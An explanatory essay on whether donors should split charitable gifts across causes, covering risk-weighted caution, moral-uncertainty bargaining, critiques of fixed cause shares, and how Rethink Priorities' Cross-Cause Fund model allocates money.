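The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different kind of caution. In a lecture for the Global Priorities Institute (2019), a research centre at Oxford, she argued that a rational person can give extra weight to how things turn out in the worse cases. Suppose a dollar to either of two charities does 1 or 3 units of good, with equal and independent chances. Two dollars to one charity do 2 or 6 units. A dollar to each does 2, 4 or 6. Both plans average 4 units, but on Buchak's approach a cautious donor starts with the worst result and gives each possible improvement less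 weight than its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, which is one option among many, the scores are:

$$\text{one charity}=2+0.5^2\times4=3$$

$$\text{split}=2+0.75^2\times2+0.25^2\times2=3.25$$

Splitting the money is better, and would still be better if one charity were slightly worse than the other. This argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns, so it applies to $2 as well as to $2 million.

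Buchak also disagrees with Snowden about choosing for others. Suppose a friend has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would mildly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should use ice on your friend's unless you know he would take the risk. He could complain that you were too reckless, but not that you were too careful. She concludes that we should be as cautious as is reasonable when we choose for other people.

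It isn't clear that this applies to charity. Heat could leave your friend worse off than doing nothing would, whereas a failed charity usually leaves people as they were. The two-person case above is closer to a donor's choice, and in that case the safe option makes each person's prospects worse.

Even if Buchak's view is right, it often doesn't support splitting a small gift. Her calculation assumes that the state of the world is otherwise certain, but if most other donors already support charity A, a cautious donor can reduce the overall risk by giving everything to B. She mainly wants effective altruists to diversify as a group. Most of the pledge donations in GWWC's records went to human wellbeing, so someone who wanted to balance that group's giving might put a whole gift into animal welfare or catastrophic risks.

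Among programmes with equal expected value, her kind of caution also favours those that make a disaster less likely over health programmes. But in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew argues that if longtermists are right about what is valuable, decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes don't favour their projects and sometimes even favour hastening extinction. A long future full of suffering could be worse than no future, so a cautious donor's choice depends heavily on which outcome they fear most. Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude, and many people would take the result as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong.

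Donors may also dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose each charity in Buchak's example has somewhere between a 25% and a 75% chance of doing 3 units per dollar, and any increase in one charity's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. Giving $2 to one charity then has an expected value between 3 and 5, while splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 4. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will prefer the split, however small the gift. But Buchak tentatively thinks we should be neutral about ambiguity in moral decisions, so she doesn't offer this as a reason to diversify.

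A stricter kind of caution ignores probabilities altogether. The minimax regret rule tells donors to minimise the most they could lose by having chosen wrongly. Suppose a dollar does between 0 and $a$ units of good in one cause and between 0 and $b$ in another, and the donor gives a share $s$ to the first. If only the first cause turns out to be any good, the donor has lost up to $(1-s)a$ per dollar. If only the second does, the loss is up to $sb$. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal:

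$$(1-s)a=sb\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the best cases are 3 and 1, the first cause gets 75% of the money. The shares are the same for a gift of any size, but they depend entirely on guesses about the best cases. If the best case for preventing extinction is 1,000 times better than the best case for malaria nets, 99.9% of the money goes to preventing extinction, however unlikely that best case is. Donors who split their giving because they distrust huge speculative numbers would end up with a split based on those numbers.

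### Splitting by credence

Another way to justify a split is to treat moral uncertainty as a disagreement to settle by compromise. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) begin *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* with a case they call "Torn Up", in which Jane wants to give away her fortune but can't decide which of two moral theories is right. Under one, she should fund deworming pills for children far away, and under the other, soup kitchens nearby. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should make a proportional split, dividing the money according to her credence in each theory.

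The most popular rule among philosophers who study moral uncertainty gives a different answer. It tells Jane to score each option by the strength of the reasons for it under each theory, weight the scores by her credences, and choose the highest total. GWWC's co-founders, MacAskill and Ord, are among the rule's leading defenders. Say Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar to deworming is five times as good as a dollar to soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that reverses those values. If she gives $d$ per cent of her money to deworming, the weighted total is

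$$0.6\,(100+4d)+0.4\,(500-4d)=260+0.8d$$

The total rises with $d$, so she should give everything to deworming, for a score of 340. A 60–40 split scores 308. When returns don't diminish, a split can match the best score under this rule only if the options happen to tie.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a bargaining procedure instead. Jane imagines a representative for each theory and gives each one a share of her money equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals that leave both sides better off by their own standards. In "Torn Up" they have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her money in proportion to her credences.

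In another case, one theory favours fertility treatment, because more happy people make the world better, and the other favours contraception, because creating people harms them. Jane thinks the two theories are equally likely to be true. If she gave half her money to each programme, the donations would cancel out by either theory's measure. Suppose each theory's representative values giving everything to their preferred programme at 10, to the opposing programme at −10, and to malaria nets at 3. They will agree to give everything to nets, because 3 is better than the 0 they would get without a deal. When several deals are possible, Jane picks the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash.

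This method doesn't need a common unit, so a donor can divide a gift between causes without deciding how many hens are worth one person. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten also multiplies the product of the gains by ten, so the same deal still has the highest product. The method also prevents a theory from taking over the whole budget because its stakes are enormous. If Jane has 1% credence in a religion on which saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life, its representative controls 1% of the money. Under the rule that adds up weighted scores, that religion could determine the whole gift.

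Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that Jane's gift is too small to affect the returns to any cause, so their argument applies directly to small donors. But it doesn't generally support equal shares. Someone with 60% credence in a moral theory that favours global health, 30% in one that favours animals and 10% in one that favours the far future would divide $3,000 into $1,800, $900 and $300, unless the representatives found a better deal.

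If we can compare values across the theories, Jane gives up expected good by splitting, as the scores of 308 and 340 show. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt that we can always make such comparisons, and they think a good compromise between moral theories is more appealing than an optimal gamble. They acknowledge that not everyone shares their intuition about "Torn Up". Readers who don't share it can still value the procedure for avoiding a common unit, but they have less reason to make the proportional split its starting point.

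The result can also depend on how many decisions the donor considers together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. Under utilitarianism the donation matters more than the killing, while under common-sense morality the killing matters more. If she bargains between the theories over both decisions together, she follows each theory on the decision it treats as more important, so she kills nobody and gives the whole $1 million to reducing extinction risk. She can't make this trade if she takes the decisions separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider together all the decisions she can realistically make now. That gives a sensible answer for Jenny,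 but it is less clear how far ahead a donor should bargain after pledging 10% of a lifetime's income.

Finally, the procedure applies only to moral uncertainty, and many disagreements about causes are partly factual. If Jane's only doubt about AI safety research is whether it will work, she can multiply each cause's possible benefits by their probabilities and give everything to the cause with the highest expected benefit. If she doubts how much people who don't yet exist should count, the bargaining argument gives her a reason to split even a $100 donation.

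## The case for comparing causes directly instead of fixing shares

Donors who fix their shares in advance commit money before they know what it will buy. Nuño Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder who does this every year can end up with less of everything it values.

Suppose a funder gives $1 a year to each of two causes. In year one, a dollar buys 4 units of good in cause A or 1 unit in cause B. In year two the figures reverse.

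| Plan | Good done in cause A | Good done in cause B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to each cause every year | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| $2 to A in year one, $2 to B in year two | 8 | 8 |

Moving one dollar to A in the first year and one to B in the second gains 3 units of each. The units could be healthy years for people in A and better years for hens in B, and this plan would still be better without anyone deciding how many hens a person is worth. Open Philanthropy set up its 2018 buckets partly because it doubted there was a neutral scale for such comparisons. The argument is a problem for that reasoning because it doesn't need such a scale.

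The funder's choices also contradict each other. Leaving a dollar in B in year one makes sense only if a unit of good in B is worth at least four in A, but leaving a dollar in A in year two makes sense only if a unit in A is worth at least four in B.

The gain depends on the figures reversing. If they don't, cause B has given up its money for nothing. The objection is also strongest against shares that are fixed year by year. Open Philanthropy's buckets held capital that staff could save, so B's staff could have kept their first dollar for the better year without making any deal. But A can reach 8 units only by spending a dollar it doesn't have yet, so B would have to lend it that dollar.

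Large funders have good reason to change budgets gradually, because a charity that loses its income in year one may have no staff left to spend a double budget in year two. In the example, B gains from the swap only if a dollar in year two still buys more than 2.5 units after the lean year. If it buys 2, B ends up with 4 units instead of 5. This doesn't justify keeping the same shares indefinitely, and it hardly applies to someone whose $1,000 is a tiny part of any charity's income.

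### Trades, loans and bets between worldviews

One remedy is to keep the shares but let representatives of each worldview trade, as they did in Jane's case. They could strike deals year by year or agree on a fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of good. Sempere doubts that this would serve the funder well, because the rate would depend on which side bargained harder. He suspects that funders would do better to work out how much they value each outcome, then move money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in every cause and every year.

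He admits that nobody can yet do this properly. Estimates are fairly advanced for global health, new for animal welfare and very rudimentary for longtermist work. He guesses that better ones would cost a funder like Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, a small part of a fortune in the tens of billions. Someone giving $4,000 a year has to rely on other people's estimates.

If advocates of different worldviews do bargain, final spending can differ greatly from the starting shares. Suppose two advocates control $100 each and pool the $200 for a project that neither ranks first. With constant returns, both gain if each considers the project more than half as good per dollar as their own favourite. Pandemic prevention might meet that condition for a global health advocate and a longtermist, but few projects would meet it for a longtermist and someone who cares mainly about hens.

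Loans between the shares can move much more money. If the next decade of AI development will be decisive on the longtermist view, the donor could borrow from the other shares now and repay them later from the longtermist share. A donor who started with three equal shares would then spend almost the whole budget on AI, while still taking animal welfare and global health just as seriously. The donor could also set up bets between the shares. For example, the donor might move money from global health to AI today, in return for a larger sum for global health if AI progress turns out to be slow.

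The trouble with both arrangements is that the debt may not be repaid. If AI progress stalls, money for AI safety may run out just when the debt is due. Or the longtermist may have found a new emergency and sincerely believe that repaying would be wrong. A foundation can hold its own departments to a deal, but separate donors have no easy way to enforce one, and a single donor has only a promise to themselves. Anyone who lends a bucket's money for ten years should allow for a fair chance that it won't be repaid.

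### The effect of other donors' money

A share based on credence takes no account of what everyone else gives. Suppose you think the best division of all the money going to two causes is 60% to A and 40% to B, but other donors have already given $90 million to A and $10 million to B. If returns diminish so that good done rises with the logarithm of each budget, the next dollar does six times as much good in B:

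$$\frac{0.4/10}{0.6/90}=6$$

A small donor should then give everything to B. Dividing the gift 60–40 would match the ideal split of total funding but do much less good.

The comparison also depends on future gifts from other donors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that its co-founders had all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledge sets how much they will give but leaves open which causes will get it. If most of the money goes to AI safety, small gifts to that cause will matter less once it arrives, though they could matter more before then if they help build organisations that can use it. If most of it goes to malaria, the advice for global health donors will change instead. Coefficient Giving's lower standard for health grants already partly reflects the money it expects from new donors.

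Other funders may also react to a gift. If a foundation always tops up an AI group to the same budget, your $1,000 for that group leaves the foundation with $1,000 to spend on something else. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists this among the effects its model doesn't fully capture, because there is little data on what funders would otherwise have done.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund works

Rethink Priorities (2026) uses that model to run the Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in May with eight recipients as an alternative to choosing shares by cause. By the organization's count, only 2% of the effort effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025 went into comparing causes. Unlike GWWC's All Causes Bundle, the fund recalculates its shares as its estimates change.

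| Cause area | Recipient funds | What the model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell All Grants Fund, Lead Exposure Action Fund | Years of life saved, years of illness or disability averted, and one-year doublings of income |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund's general farm animal fund and its cage-free fund | Years of suffering avoided, by species |
| Catastrophic risks | Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Frontier AI Fund, Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | Expected years of life saved |

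At launch, the model worked in five steps:

1. Researchers estimate how much good each fund does with an extra dollar and how quickly this falls as the fund grows. They record the good done in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. This gives a grid of 48 figures.
2. They define 14 worldviews. Each one sets the value of a hen's year or a doubled income against a year of human life, the weight of each future period, an attitude to risk, and a discount for the chance that AI will undo other work.
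3. The model uses each worldview to turn each fund's grid into a single score.
4. Nine methods of combining the worldviews each divide an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time. After each step, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received money.
5. Rethink Priorities gives each method a credence and takes the weighted average of the nine results.

The nine include Nash bargaining, which Kaczmarek and colleagues used for Jane, and the rule that adds up scores weighted by credence. Rethink Priorities has since cut the list to six and now sets a separate AI adjustment for each fund.

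The first step takes a lot of judgement even where data exist. For cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities combined two estimates for the charity The Humane League. An outside evaluator had put its 2025 work at 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar. The charity's own figure was 2 hens per dollar over ten years. Rethink Priorities multiplied that figure by between 6 and 15, to allow for reforms arriving sooner than they otherwise would, and then cut it by 70% because the next dollar probably does less than past ones did. The combined estimate was about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. When Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on this work, questioned the method, Rethink Priorities found that it had mistakenly published the top of the range as 22, and corrected it. It also agreed with him that the effect of the next dollar is what matters, but it had found no good direct estimate of that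 effect.

Commenters on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* put the launch share for animal welfare at 46%, with 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund and 33% for the two Navigation funds. That left 54% for health and catastrophic risks together. The shares change as Rethink Priorities revises its model, and the latest ones are on its *Cross-Cause Fund* site. Rethink Priorities is less sure of the split between AI, biosecurity and nuclear work than of the other splits, because it depends on how much each of these risks adds to the chance of extinction.

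Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share for animal welfare to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and results that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The share stops growing once the best animal projects are fully funded, because global health can absorb more money while remaining highly cost-effective.

Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was just over $700,000. The model assumes a budget of $200 million, allocated in $2 million steps, so this was about 0.35% of the budget and less than one step. Diminishing returns are a sound reason to spread $200 million over eight funds, but they barely affect $700,000. Rethink Priorities answers that each gift is part of a "megadonor" whose combined giving could use up the best opportunities. That argument holds if many large donors follow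 the same advice. Until they do, the fund's own reasoning about the next dollar seems to favour a more concentrated split, at least under any one worldview.

### How the split responds to AI and the far future

At launch, the model cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make today's projects irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, acknowledged that he did not derive this figure from a rigorous model. He based it on his own judgement and informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs.

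The figure has little support, but the split does not seem to depend much on it. Rethink Priorities found that raising the discount to 90% sent little more money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

In a made-up example, a hen fund scores 100 before the discount, 60 after a 40% cut and 10 after a 90% cut. Under a cautious worldview that scores the AI fund at 1, the hen fund ranks first after either cut. Under a longtermist worldview that scores the AI fund at 1,000, the AI fund ranks first even before the discount. Raising the cut from 40% to 90% changes the first choice only under worldviews that score the AI fund between 10 and 60.

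Davis gives a similar explanation. Long shots still look poor under a cautious worldview even when other work becomes less effective, and diminishing returns limit how much more AI can get under worldviews that already favour it. Some methods of combining worldviews also limit any one worldview's influence, however high its scores. So the AI share depends much more on attitudes to risk than on the 40%. For example, one of the model's risk profiles discounts the best 2.5% of simulated results, a threshold Rethink Priorities describes as a judgement call. If most of an AI fund's expected value comes from a few enormous successes, changing that threshold could matter more than changing the AI discount.

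The same discussion also covered how much weight to give effects more than 500 years away. The model multiplies the good done in each period by that period's weight and adds up the results. A fund might do 10 units of good in the next five years and a million units after year 500. It would score 10 if the distant period counted for nothing, but 10,010 if it counted for 1%.

Rethink Priorities confirmed that the split can be sensitive to this choice, and said that using many worldviews reduces the problem. Five of its 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, ignored everything beyond 100 years. Under a very cautious worldview, a donor might also avoid some AI or biosecurity grants because they could make extinction more likely. Using many worldviews keeps the split from depending entirely on one number, but the 30% is another judgement, and it helps determine how much money depends on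 the far future.

Grilo thought it inconsistent to include such distant effects while leaving out soil animals, since farming reforms may affect many of them by changing how much land people use. Nick Laing, another commenter, would have left out both. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities replied that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad overall. This is a fair reason to start with extinction, but the far-future estimates assume that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Duffy accepts that this assumption may be wrong.

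### Donor Compass and the question of bias

Donors can test their assumptions with Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass*, a free quiz that asks four main questions and suggests a split. Grilo objected that its lowest option above zero for animals counts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a person's. Weighting animals by their number of neurons would put a shrimp at about a millionth, which is 1,000 times less. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is deliberately simple and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode.

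That is a weak answer for most users. Another commenter on the launch announcement compared the advanced mode to a raw spreadsheet full of unexplained terms, and was "baffled" by the quiz's question about AI, where 0% means no adjustment but could easily be read as giving AI safety no value. The gap in the options matters because Rethink Priorities itself warns that small changes in the weight of invertebrates can move a lot of money.

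Laing was mainly concerned about the people making these choices. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and its ranking showed a strong leaning towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, with nobody especially interested in global health. Davis answered that the researchers Laing had listed were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had begun her career in global health research, and that the organisation's health researchers had commented on the assumptions. Davis doubted that any effective altruist organisation was free of bias and didn't claim that the team was, but he asked critics to point to specific errors.

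Publishing the assumptions does make that possible, as Grilo's correction shows. But the fund is meant for donors who don't have time to check them, so they still have reason to care who made the choices. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants or commissions from the organisations behind most of the funds it supports. In May it promised a detailed analysis of which inputs affect the split most, but in November the analysis was still in preparation. That analysis would help donors more than further argument about anyone's background.

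### Whether the model gets rid of buckets

No cause has a fixed share in this model. If cage-free campaigns become more expensive, a donor can move money from them to lead exposure or AI after the next calculation, without renegotiating a budget. This removes much of the waste in Sempere's example, as long as the estimates are good enough to show the change.

The judgement that used to set the shares now goes into two sets of credences. Jane's case shows why the second set, her credences in the methods for dividing the money, matters. Adding up weighted scores gives everything to deworming, while a proportional split gives it 60%. If she has equal credence in these two methods and averages their results, deworming gets 80%, which neither method produces on its own.

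Averaging in this way is itself a proportional split, because it assigns each method a share of the budget in proportion to the credence placed in it, then divides that share according to the method. It involves no bargaining between methods, so it could miss the kind of gains Sempere describes. Rethink Priorities thinks no method deserves more than half the credence, and acknowledges that the choice of method affects the result.

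Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible as the one it publishes. Its model still has an advantage over a split chosen by instinct, because a donor who dislikes the result can find the assumption behind it and change it in Donor Compass. The pooled fund will use a donor's own split only on request and only for gifts of more than $500,000. Smaller donors who disagree with the credences would have to give directly to the recipient funds.
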